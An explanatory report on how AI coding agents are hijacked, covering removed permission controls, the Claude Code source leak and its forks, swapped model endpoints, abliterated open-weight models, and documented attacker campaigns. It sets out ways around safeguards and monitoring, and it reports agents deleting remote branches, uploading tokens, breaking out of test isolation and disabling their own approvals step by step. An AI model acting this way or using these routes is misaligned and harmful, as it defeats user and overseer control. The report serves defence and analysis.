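# Hijacking AI coding agents: removed permission controls, substituted models and the defences

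## The parts of a coding agent and the limits each part sets

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands on a computer. Programmers use coding agents to fix bugs, write new features and maintain existing projects. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 widely used coding agents.

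The harness is the software around the model. It sends text to the model and carries out the actions the model requests. The underlying model usually runs on its maker's servers, and the harness reaches it over a network at an address called the model endpoint. Hijacking a coding agent means altering the harness, its settings or its connection to the model so that the agent no longer works within the limits its maker or user chose. A hijacked agent may stop asking permission, send its requests to a different model, or run unattended for hours.

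Much of what an agent can do comes from the harness, because every action passes through it. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, cite a test of 50 programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% in one harness and 12% in another. Safety depends on the harness for the same reason.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. A harness turns that text into actions by running a loop, which has the same basic structure in nearly every product.

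The harness first assembles the text the model will read. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Michael Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, lists what this text contains in Codex, including the tools the model may call, standing instructions, a description of the sandbox (the limits the operating system sets on files and networks), any preferences the user has written down, the current folder and, last, the user's message. OpenAI's server fixes the order of the opening parts and writes one of them, the system message. The harness supplies everything else.

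The model then responds with either a final message for the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command to run. The harness checks the tool call against its permission controls, the rules that allow an action, block it or ask the user to decide. If the action is allowed, the operating system carries it out. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which responds again.

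Codex resends the whole conversation with each request, partly so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it, as Bolin explains. The model therefore has no information about the computer except what the harness sends. If an altered harness falsely reports that the user approved a command or that a test passed, the model has no independent way to verify this, because any check it requested would go through the same harness.

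### One harmless request, check by check

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an agent fixing the failing tests in one file over four rounds. In the first, the model calls a tool to run the test suite, and three tests fail. In the second, it calls tools to read the source file and the test file. In the third, it calls tools to edit the source file and run the tests again, and all three pass. The last response contains no tool call, only a sentence telling the developer that the bug is fixed.

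When a Claude Code user has chosen to approve actions by hand, the harness stops before the first command, which runs the tests, and shows the command with a short description. The user can approve it once, approve that command from now on, or refuse. If the user refuses and types a comment, the harness sends the comment to the model as the reason, and the model carries on working. If the user refuses without a comment, the harness stops the agent and waits for the user. Reading the two files needs no approval because they are in the project folder. The edit does need approval, and an approval for edits lasts at most until the session ends, whereas a saved approval for the test command carries over to later sessions in the same project.

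However, Claude Code no longer uses manual approval by default. New interactive sessions start with a second model, a classifier, reviewing actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic, the harness first applies any rules the user has written, then allows reads and most edits inside the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. The developer's edit would therefore go through unreviewed, while the test command would go to the classifier unless a rule already allowed it. When the harness calls the classifier itself, it leaves out file contents and command output so that hostile text in a file cannot reach the classifier directly. In many sessions, the review now happens on the provider's servers, alongside the model's response. Even then, the harness on the developer's machine receives the verdict and has to act on it.

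For Codex, by contrast, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends letting the agent read and edit files and run commands in a version-controlled project without asking, with the network switched off. Codex would ask the developer for approval only if a test tried to download something or the model tried to change a file outside the project.

Approving the test command permits more than it appears to, because a test suite is a program that can open files and start other programs. Anthropic's rules about which files an agent may touch apply to the agent's own file tools and to shell commands that the harness recognises, but not to a script that opens files by itself. The sandbox described in Anthropic's *Sandboxing* does restrict such a script, because the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on the test command and every process it starts. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has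 to restrict both files and network, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out private keys, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, so external tools that the user connects have to supply their own limits.

Two more limits apply to the developer's request on the provider's side, and the developer will probably notice neither. The underlying model is trained to refuse certain requests, though fixing a test is not one of them. The provider also receives the text of each request under the developer's account and can check it for signs of misuse.

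### Five limits

The request has now met five separate limits, which differ in where they run and in who can change them.

| Limit | What it does | Where it runs | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness's instructions to the model | Tell the model how to behave, which tools it has and when to ask | The harness assembles them, usually on the user's machine; they have effect only through the model's responses | The user, anyone who can edit the project's instruction files, and anyone who can alter the harness |
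| Permission controls | Allow an action, block it or ask the user | In the harness; in some sessions a provider's server supplies the verdict | The user, within any policy an administrator imposes; anyone who can alter the harness |
| Sandbox | Restricts the files and networks that commands can reach | In the operating system or a virtual machine | Whoever launches the agent; if an administrator has put the whole agent inside a virtual machine, only the administrator |
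| The model's refusals | Withhold help with certain requests | Wherever the underlying model runs, usually the provider's servers | The provider, by training; for an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, anyone with suitable hardware |
| The provider's monitoring of accounts | Looks for misuse in an account's requests and can lead to suspension | The provider's servers | The provider alone |

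The instructions are the weakest of the five, since nothing enforces them. Anthropic says of its own product that instructions shape what the model attempts but don't change what the harness permits. In Codex, a paragraph describes the sandbox's limits to the model, and the operating system enforces them. The operating system would still block the same files without the paragraph, but if the sandbox were removed and the paragraph kept, the limits would depend entirely on the model's compliance.

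A model's compliance with its instructions can provide substantial protection. After OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during internal security tests in July 2026, the company built an evaluation to measure how readily its models attack systems outside their task. Gertler and colleagues report that the rate of such attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the models with its production harness and instructions instead of the research set-up. This is one company's result on one evaluation, and it does not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the rest of the harness.

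A check in the harness works without the model's cooperation. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested one on a mundane fault, coding agents' tendency to choose outdated versions of third-party software. The check inspected each choice before it was written to disk and blocked outdated versions. With the check in place, Claude Opus 5.5 first chose an outdated version in 42 of 144 runs, and in 39 of those 42 it ended on the newest. The experiment compared the check only with no intervention, so it doesn't show how well a written instruction would have worked.

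Permission controls and the sandbox fail separately, and Gertler and colleagues give an example of each. A command that stays inside its sandbox can still wipe out the project it is working on, which is a failure of permissions. A cautious approval policy does not help against a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

Changing a harness's settings can greatly change how often attacks succeed, even when the model stays the same. Zhu and colleagues ran six harnesses with GLM-5.2 on 23 programming tasks in which they had planted misleading or malicious material. Turning on automatic approval raised the share of planted attacks that succeeded from 29.2% to 95.6%, but the agents also completed more of their legitimate work. Cutting off the network lowered attack success from 57.1% to 0.8% and reduced completed work by 24.5 percentage points. This trade-off explains a lot about why honest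 users loosen the controls, and why some might willingly use a modified agent that never interrupts them. Across the 40 harnesses, about half of the security mechanisms the researchers could confirm are off until the user turns them on.

Organisations try to control an agent's settings with a managed policy, which an administrator imposes and an ordinary user cannot override. How well the policy is enforced depends on how it reaches the machine. Anthropic describes the settings it delivers from its own servers as "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and says that users can bypass them without administrator rights on a computer the organisation does not manage. Settings installed by device-management software are stronger, because the operating system can protect the file from editing. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, Codex applies cloud-delivered rules on a best-effort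 basis, and runs without them if the download fails and the machine holds no valid earlier copy.

Editing a harness cannot change the provider's refusals or monitoring, but the harness determines where requests are sent. Bolin writes that Codex's model endpoint is configurable and works with any server that implements the same interface. This is useful to companies, which often pass their traffic through a gateway, a relay that can record requests or forward them to a model the company chooses. It also lets someone move an agent off its usual provider altogether, and that provider's refusals and monitoring then no longer apply to the agent.

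### Three situations

Whether a given limit is any use depends on who is trying to get past it, and there are three situations to keep apart.

In situation A, the attacker runs their own copy of a coding agent on their own machine and uses it against an outside target. A harness to modify is easy to get. Codex is open source, and the code of Claude Code leaked in March 2026 through what Anthropic called a packaging error. *Inside Claude Code* reports that people then copied it more than 40,000 times. The instructions, permission controls and sandbox give little protection here, because they exist mainly to protect the user from the agent, and the user is the attacker, who can remove them. The provider's model may still refuse requests, and its monitoring may detect the attack, but only while the attacker's requests go to that provider.

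In situation B, the attacker gives someone else an altered copy. It might be a fork (a modified version that its author maintains separately from the original) that promises fewer interruptions, or a package with a name one letter away from the real one. The victim installs it and gives it the access any coding agent needs, which includes a project, a working account and often the passwords and keys on a developer's machine. The copy may well fix failing tests when asked, but it could also run a second command that never appears on the screen, or display a permission prompt whose answer has no effect. Only limits outside the harness still apply to it, such as those set by a virtual machine in which the victim's employer runs the whole agent, or by the provider's servers if the copy still uses them.

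In situation C, the attacker changes an agent already installed on a victim's machine. The program itself may be genuine, because the attacker can instead change its settings, instruction files, connected tools or model endpoint. The attacker first needs a way in, such as malicious software that has already run on the machine or a downloaded project that carries its own agent settings. Claude Code defends against such projects by holding back their permission-granting rules until the user accepts a dialog saying that they trust the folder. It immediately applies rules that only restrict the agent. Connected tools can also become a threat after installation. Gertler and colleagues describe the "rug-pull", in which a tool changes after a user has vetted it but is still trusted.

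B and C can leave a victim with exactly the same altered program, but in B the victim chose to install it and could have checked it first. In C someone else put it there, so the victim had no such chance and has every reason to keep trusting an agent that had worked properly until then.

### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

Two better-known attacks on AI systems are easy to confuse with hijacking by altered tooling. Both work through what the model reads and can succeed even when nobody has altered the harness.

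Jailbreaking means persuading a model to help with something it would otherwise refuse, normally through a cleverly worded request from the user. It does not change the permission controls, so the harness can still block a destructive command that a jailbroken model has agreed to run. Altering the harness can remove every permission prompt, but it may leave the model as likely to refuse as before. An attacker in situation A who wants help with a plainly criminal task may therefore need to do both, or may switch to a model that refuses less.

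Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that the model will read while working, such as a web page, a bug report or a file in the project. The attacker is a third party, and the user is the victim. Zhu and colleagues cite a case in which text in the titles of bug reports caused an agent to run shell commands, in a replica of an automated workflow belonging to the coding agent Cline. The harness works as designed in such a case. It passes the text to the model, receives a tool call and applies its rules, but the tool call serves the attacker instead of the user. Permission controls and the sandbox remain in force and may stop the action, which is why the planted attacks in the GLM-5.2 experiment succeeded so much more often once automatic approval was on.

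The categories overlap at one point. An agent can edit files, and its own settings are often files, so an injected instruction can provide the foothold that situation C requires. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks attempts to start another agent with no approvals and no sandbox, and attempts to point a project's model or service address at an unrelated outside host. Gradual changes are a harder case. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to change files, and finally switches off the approval that governed that tool. Each change could pass for routine maintenance, and a reviewer who looked at them one at a time might approve all three.

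## Removing the permission controls

A coding agent can lose its permission controls in three ways. The vendor may supply a documented mode that turns off permission prompts. A user, or anyone who can edit the user's files, may change the settings so that the prompts rarely appear. Or a programmer may modify the harness itself and run that build instead of the original. A modified build can change the most about the agent, and an administrator can do the least about it.

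| Way of removing the checks | What changes | Whether a managed policy can prevent it | Limits that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented no-prompt mode | The harness stops asking | Yes, on machines the organisation controls | The harness's instructions, the model's refusals, the provider's monitoring, and the sandbox unless the mode turns that off too |
| Changed settings | The harness asks about fewer actions | Partly, by fixing some settings centrally | The same limits, plus prompts for whatever the settings don't cover |
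| Altered build | Any part of the harness, including its instructions to the model | Not by itself, because an altered harness can ignore the policy | Any sandbox imposed from outside the harness; the model's refusals and the provider's monitoring, as long as requests still go to that provider |

### The mode without prompts

Claude Code and Codex each have a mode in which the agent acts without asking for permission. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes its version as unsafe in most situations. Its engineers keep a log of agents that took more initiative than their users intended. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

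Vendors ship such a mode anyway, partly because many agents run where nobody can answer a prompt. For example, a company's server may start an agent every time a programmer submits a change, and a request for approval would stall the job. Prompts are a milder problem in long tasks. Anthropic notes in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that a user who has to approve every step can't start a large job and walk away.

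The other reason is approval fatigue, in which people who see the same question all day stop reading it. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97% (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. But users reject 39% of the written plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests they do push back when a question gives them something to judge.

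Anthropic also tested the prompts on 1,053 paid testers doing a coding task. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, so developers might do better on their own machines. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace the prompts with a classifier by default. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were the same throughout.

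Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving the agents' actions. In a survey of 202 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of those who carefully review most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one kind of agent action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a gap small enough to be chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more actions without looking closely, so permission prompts may get the least attention from the people who delegate the most.

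Users could skip permission prompts at much lower risk in a sandbox. Anthropic says its sandbox takes work to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Turning the prompts off takes no work, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them off. Automated pipelines cannot account for this figure, because interactive sessions have a person at the keyboard.

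How much these users give up depends on the model. Anthropic paid the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each, on agents that were current in July 2026. With permission prompts off and no classifier in their place, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The gap is large, though the test left out the protections that both companies build into their own browser tools. Users who remove the permission controls rely on the model's own resistance to text planted by third parties. If the user is the attacker, the relevant limit is the model's refusals.

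### Changed settings

Most users loosen the controls gradually, telling the harness to stop asking about one command, then another. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used the no-prompt mode or told the harness not to ask again about shell commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets shell commands through, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

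Many of these rules are far broader than they look. Anthropic finds that 5% of them allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program written in a language such as Python. The two are nearly equivalent in practice, because the agent can write a Python program that does whatever a shell command could. A developer who adds such a rule probably only wants the tests to run without interruption.

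Claude Code's classifier mode suspends these broad rules, since they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to suspend is bound to be incomplete.

Changing an agent's settings does not alter its program file, so checking that file would reveal nothing wrong. An intruder could leave a victim's settings looking much like those of a developer who had turned off permission prompts to save time.

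### The leak of 31 March 2026

A closed product like Claude Code used to be harder to alter, because Anthropic distributes it in a compressed form that people can run but cannot easily read. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic released a routine update, version 2.1.88, through npm, the public registry from which developers download packages. The update contained a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed program to its original code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's own cloud storage. The security researcher Chaofan Shou spotted it and made the discovery public. The Hacker News (2026) counted nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines.

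On 31 March, Anthropic confirmed the leak, blaming human error in packaging and denying that anyone had breached its systems. It withdrew the version. Roy Paz, a security researcher at LayerX, thought someone had taken a shortcut around the usual release checks, but Anthropic denied this to Fortune (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). If Anthropic is right, its normal checks let the file through. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

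The leak exposed the harness, including the guardrails and instructions it places around the model. It also revealed dozens of finished but unreleased features, among them an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is idle. It did not expose the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, and Anthropic said that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nolan reports Paz's worry that the code could help capable attackers understand how Anthropic deploys its models and look for ways around its safeguards. That risk is real, but the code gives attackers far less than the model itself would.

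People copied the leaked code to GitHub, a code-sharing site, within hours. Anthropic demanded its removal under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law that makes hosting sites remove material when a copyright owner complains. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, including the first copy and all its forks. Some belonged to developers who had done nothing wrong. One of them, Theo, had a fork that contained only his own small edit to an instruction file and none of the leaked code. The technology writer Gergely Orosz called the takedown an abuse of the law.

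Anthropic soon narrowed its claim to just under a hundred copies, according to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*. Even the original claim probably missed most copies. The 8,100 disabled repositories were about a fifth of the total, if the count of more than 40,000 forks in *Inside Claude Code* is right.

Takedowns also could not easily remove rewrites of the code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that one programmer used AI tools to translate the code into other languages, and it stayed available. The makers of a Python rewrite, who worked with OpenAI's Codex, say that it contains none of Anthropic's files. heise online adds that Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and that American courts do not grant copyright in works that an AI creates entirely by itself. People at Anthropic directed the work, which weakens the case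 against copyright, but anyone who received a takedown notice could still use that case to dispute it.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a public record of AI incidents, listed the leak as a violation of intellectual property rights. OECD's *Anthropic Faces Security Scrutiny After Claude Code and Mythos AI Leaks* (2026) mentions no physical harm, and the damage on record at that point was to Anthropic's business.

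### What the forks advertise and what they change

The makers of some later forks said they had removed the guardrails. The word covers several things, and a fork can remove only those in the harness.

The permission prompts are in the harness, so a fork can delete them, though Anthropic's own no-prompt mode already skips most of them. A fork can also delete the instructions that the harness sends to the model, which the documented mode does not do. This could matter quite a lot, since OpenAI measured a drop in attacks with its production harness and instructions. A fork's maker can also replace the instructions with new ones, which starts to resemble a jailbreak.

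The model's refusals and the provider's monitoring are out of a fork's reach for as long as it sends its requests to Anthropic. So is part of the defence against prompt injection, because the probe that Anthropic uses to scan web pages and command output for planted instructions runs on its servers. The promise of removed guardrails is therefore partly true of the harness and false of the model. (Some forks accept any model, which gets round the problem by giving up Claude altogether.)

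Real attackers do run into limits outside the harness. The security company Symantec set up a decoy AI service and captured the full instructions of an attack agent when its operators tried to use the service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an agent that never asks a human for approval, so it had no permission prompts to remove. Its operators still needed a jailbreak to get commercial models to cooperate, and they ran the agent on other people's models and accounts, which kept them anonymous and protected them from account bans. Getting around the refusals and monitoring took some effort, but the operators did not give up.

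Other promises were false. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) reports that one supposed fork, advertised as having unlocked enterprise features and no message limits, was malware. Even a genuine fork could not have lifted a Claude account's message limits, because Anthropic counts usage on its own servers.

### Whether altered copies add much

One objection is that an altered copy of a closed product seems to add little, because open-source agents already let anyone run a coding agent without checks.

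Codex is far from the only open-source agent. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026), an independent researcher working alone, tested Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode with their permission prompts off. OpenCode is open source, and he ran it with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Criminals can also download attack frameworks that already reproduce much of the structure sophisticated groups built for themselves, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Axios points out that outside developers had reverse-engineered Claude Code before the leak, so the leak was not strictly necessary even for that product.

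The leak of Claude Code's source helps competitors, but it is less clear that it helps attackers. Axios says it gives competitors a free education in building such a product. The best argument that it also helps attackers is that Claude Code is better made than most of its rivals. A fork inherits Anthropic's work on how to feed a model the right information, and a good harness can greatly raise the number of tasks that the same model solves. But an attacker who wants that quality without the permission prompts can run the genuine product in its no-prompt mode and get Anthropic's improvements as they come out. By mid-July, Anthropic's version number had gone from 2.1.88 to 2.1.205, and a fork's maker would have had to reproduce each of those changes without the source.

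Familiarity is another possible advantage of a fork. Someone who uses Claude Code every day could switch without learning anything new, and might do so just to avoid the permission prompts. But the no-prompt mode also removes those prompts, so a fork would appeal mainly to people whom that mode doesn't satisfy, such as employees whose company has disabled it.

People trust a program that calls itself Claude Code and looks like Claude Code, and they will give it their passwords and projects. They would need a reason to trust an obscure open-source agent in the same way. The objection that an attacker could use an open-source agent instead seems right when the attacker runs a private copy against an outside target. That attacker gains a little from dropping the vendor's instructions, but an open-source agent with instructions the attacker wrote would do the same job. The objection fails when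 people install a copy that somebody else has altered, because the familiar name persuades them to install it.

### Intrusions on record

Threat reports published up to early December 2026 describe no confirmed intrusion in which the attacker used an altered build of a coding agent. The attackers in these reports used ordinary products or built their own tools.

Anthropic's report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian-speaking espionage group that targeted Ukrainian and European governments customised Claude Code by editing skills, which are files of reusable instructions that the product supports for all users. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters ran some of their attacks using access keys they had stolen from victims. A Chinese-speaking group had teams of agents working in parallel on reconnaissance and on finding software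 flaws. Anthropic mentions no altered build in any of these three cases. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an earlier campaign that used a framework the attackers had built around Claude Code and standard tool connections.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) summarises a September report from Google's threat intelligence team. In one case, a criminal used an AI coding chatbot to build a multi-agent attack framework and completed a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. According to Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, even a novice breached 14 companies using vague prompts with those two tools.

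The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that nobody uses altered builds. A provider's investigators see the requests that reach its servers, not the program that sent them, so a fork that imitates the original closely could pass for it. If the fork sends its requests to another model, the provider sees nothing. The record is better evidence of what attackers need, since several serious intrusions succeeded without an altered harness. A defence that only recognises altered builds would have stopped none of those intrusions.

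When researchers have caught altered builds doing harm, the victims have been the people who installed them. Xygeni's *FauxCode When Your Reverse-Engineered Claude Code Quietly Routes Through the Attacker* documents working copies of Claude Code that sent their users' traffic through a server the attacker controlled.

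## Switching the underlying model

The altered copies that Xygeni examined kept working because a harness behaves the same way no matter which computer answers its requests. Anyone who controls the model endpoint can therefore change the underlying model without modifying the program. The screen looks the same, and the permission prompts still appear.

An attacker who has removed the permission controls from their own copy of an agent still faces the model's refusals and the provider's monitoring. Switching models is the most direct way to avoid both, because a different model may refuse less and the original provider can no longer monitor the requests. The new model may also be better or worse at the work.

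### Why one harness can use many models

Providers use only a few formats for messages between harness and model, and many accept OpenAI's, so a harness built for one provider can often connect directly to another.

Where the formats differ, a gateway can translate between them. It converts the conversation, tool descriptions and earlier results into the other model's format and forwards them. It then converts the model's answer into a tool call in the harness's format, which the harness handles as usual.

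A harness's instructions and tools may still suit one model better than another. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this with its own model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes running the same tasks with the same model settings in eight configurations of six harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. The company concluded that the model's abilities carry over well between harnesses. DeepSeek wants developers to use its model in whatever harness they already have, so it had an interest in that conclusion, but also a good reason to train the model to work well in many harnesses.

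Most people who switch models have ordinary reasons. A company can send simple requests to a cheap model and save an expensive one for hard problems, or move to a second provider when the first has an outage. Open-weight models tend to be cheaper than closed ones, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and a company can run them on its own hardware without sending confidential code to an outside provider. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, says large corporations increasingly want to do this.

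Refusals can also give an honest user a reason to switch models. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, Hugging Face needed help with reverse engineering for its investigation. Closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, blocked the work because their safeguards misclassified it as an attack. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

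A gateway often holds the access keys for every provider behind it, so an attacker who breaks into one can steal them all. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how the criminal group TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a popular gateway program, in March 2026. In a later case, an attacker used a flaw in a LiteLLM gateway to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

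Honest users also lose some protection when they switch. For example, Anthropic's probe for planted instructions does not cover requests sent to another company's model. Trajectory Labs' tests found a wide gap between models, which suggests the replacement may also be much easier to fool. Developers who switch to save money probably don't consider either problem.

### Three ways to get a model

An attacker who wants a model for their own agent can pay for a frontier model (one of the most capable available) under their own account, use someone else's access to one, or run an open-weight model on their own hardware.

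| Source of the model | Capability | Refusals | What the provider sees | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, own account | The best on the market | In force, though attackers often talk their way past them | Every request, under an account it can ban | Full price |
| Frontier model, stolen access | The same, until the access stops working | The same | Every request, under the victim's name | Little or nothing, because the victim pays |
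| Open-weight model, own hardware | Behind the best closed models overall, close to them on some tasks | The attacker can remove them | Nothing | Hardware and electricity |

Refusals stop fewer attackers than one might expect. Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence arm, collected logs that attackers had left behind from Claude Code, Codex and similar tools. Most of the attackers got the model to comply without any sophisticated technique, often just by claiming to own the systems in question. One model refused to help someone build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after it had written the basic tool. Other sessions included requests for proof of authorisation, though repeating the claim was sometimes enough. The logs come from attackers careless enough to leave them behind, and more careful ones may have fared better or worse.

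Monitoring is the bigger problem for an attacker with an account, because the provider can close the account. Some attackers use many accounts to get round this. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one China-linked group try a script that signs up for premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another group pooled its Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a gateway, so that each account carries only part of the traffic and losing one causes little disruption. Google says that such gateways can hide individual patterns of use from safety monitoring, but that providers can learn to recognise the gateways' network traffic.

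Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware avoids a provider's oversight but loses some capability. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, admits that its model trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, but reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. The largest open-weight models also need expensive servers. A China-linked group that Google tracks as UNC6508 avoided that cost by running open-weight models on machines it had broken into. Techzine says this also hid the group from commercial providers.

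Many people who use open-weight models pay the model's maker or another company to run them. This is cheap and doesn't require their own hardware, but the host can see the requests and could refuse to serve them. An attacker who uses a hosted model is relying on the host not to check the requests, or not to care what they contain.

### Open-weight models with the refusals removed

Anyone who has a model's parameters can change them to remove its refusals, a technique practitioners call abliteration (a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration"). The altered model stops refusing requests of every kind, harmful or harmless.

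An attacker rarely needs to abliterate a model, because other people publish abliterated ones. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". The number suggests that the technique is easy, but many of the models are probably variants of the same few, so attackers may not have thousands of good ones to choose from. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

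Talos's logs show one Spanish-speaking attacker switching to an uncensored model. The attacker had built an agent to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, and had spent a long time trying to get past the original model's refusals. After the switch, the work went quickly, and the attacker then let the agent go through a list of apps by itself. In at least one case, the agent copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets. The refusals had only delayed the attacker. The agent's tools and standing instructions were part of the harness, so the attacker didn't need to rebuild them for the new model.

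An open-weight model may also be quick to jailbreak even if its parameters are unchanged. Mindgard spent a week jailbreaking Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 by interfering with its standing instructions, and then got it to produce dangerous material on weapons and cyberattacks. Garraghan was less worried by the jailbreak, since jailbreaks are common, than by how much the model then produced without further prompting.

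Companies disagree about whether open weights help attackers or defenders more. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a few days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Hugging Face's experience supports the signatories on one narrow point, that defenders sometimes need a model that refuses less, but it doesn't show how much attackers gain from the same models.

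### A hacker who shopped around

On 30 July 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a fairly complete record of one attacker trying several models. The attacker is a Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai who uses the names knaithe and KnYuan. Unit 42 could read the hacker's logs because the hacker's own agent had started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed everything in it, including access keys and lists of targets.

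The hacker's main agent was Hermes Agent, an open-source framework with no safety layer of its own. It ran on DeepSeek through DeepSeek's own service. The hacker had also set up a second harness to work with the Chinese models Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. Claude Code and Codex, also on the machine, sent their requests through a third party's relay, which made the requests harder to trace. The hacker had loosened the permission controls on all four tools.

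Unit 42 reconstructed one autonomous session, from 7 May. According to *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, by the university security centre UT Austin RSOC, the hacker sent a single instruction over Telegram and left the agent to work alone. The agent looked for servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84. Only one looked vulnerable, and the attack failed because that server lacked a setting the attack needed. The agent decided Langflow was a poor target, compared ten families of products, and chose n8n, a popular program for automating office work. It found 25,209 n8n servers in China, sampled about 100, and checked the version on roughly 40. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the attack needed a form that anyone could fill in without logging in, and the agent never found one. It then scanned more than 50 other servers with the same result.

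The hacker had more success with manual attacks, which used a different set of flaws to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 servers that hosted Marimo, a program for data analysis. Unit 42 counts more than 460 attempted targets across the autonomous and manual attacks. The true number is higher, because the hacker deleted a file that listed more.

This doesn't prove that DeepSeek can't hack. The manual attacks exploited different products, and Unit 42 thinks the autonomous ones failed narrowly, since they would have worked on targets with less careful settings. But choosing a target is part of hacking. The agent chose n8n partly because the public attack code was popular on GitHub and found out only later that the attack rarely applied, whereas the hacker, working by hand, picked flaws that did.

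Unit 42 thinks the hacker took the easiest route to a permissive model, and that providers' controls probably limited what the Western models could do. The evidence for this is good for OpenAI, which confirmed that its safeguards refused requests that broke its policies, and that its systems had flagged and disabled an account it links to the campaign before Unit 42 contacted it. The evidence for Claude is much thinner, because the recovered Claude Code history holds only ten entries, nearly all of them connection tests. There is no sign that the hacker asked Claude for anything it would refuse. Price and easy access from China could also explain the preference for DeepSeek.

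Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* summarises Google's September 2026 account of a Chinese espionage group that used several Western models side by side. The group used a switching utility to send requests to Claude, Gemini or Codex, and asked for custom attack scripts, phishing messages and help with errors. It was also trying out ordinary security-testing tools for the attacks. The summary gives no reason for the switching, which might have been a refusal, a usage limit or a wish for a second answer. Each provider saw only some of the requests, so a company asked to fix a bug would have much less evidence of an attack if the request for a phishing message went to a competitor.

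### The trade in stolen access

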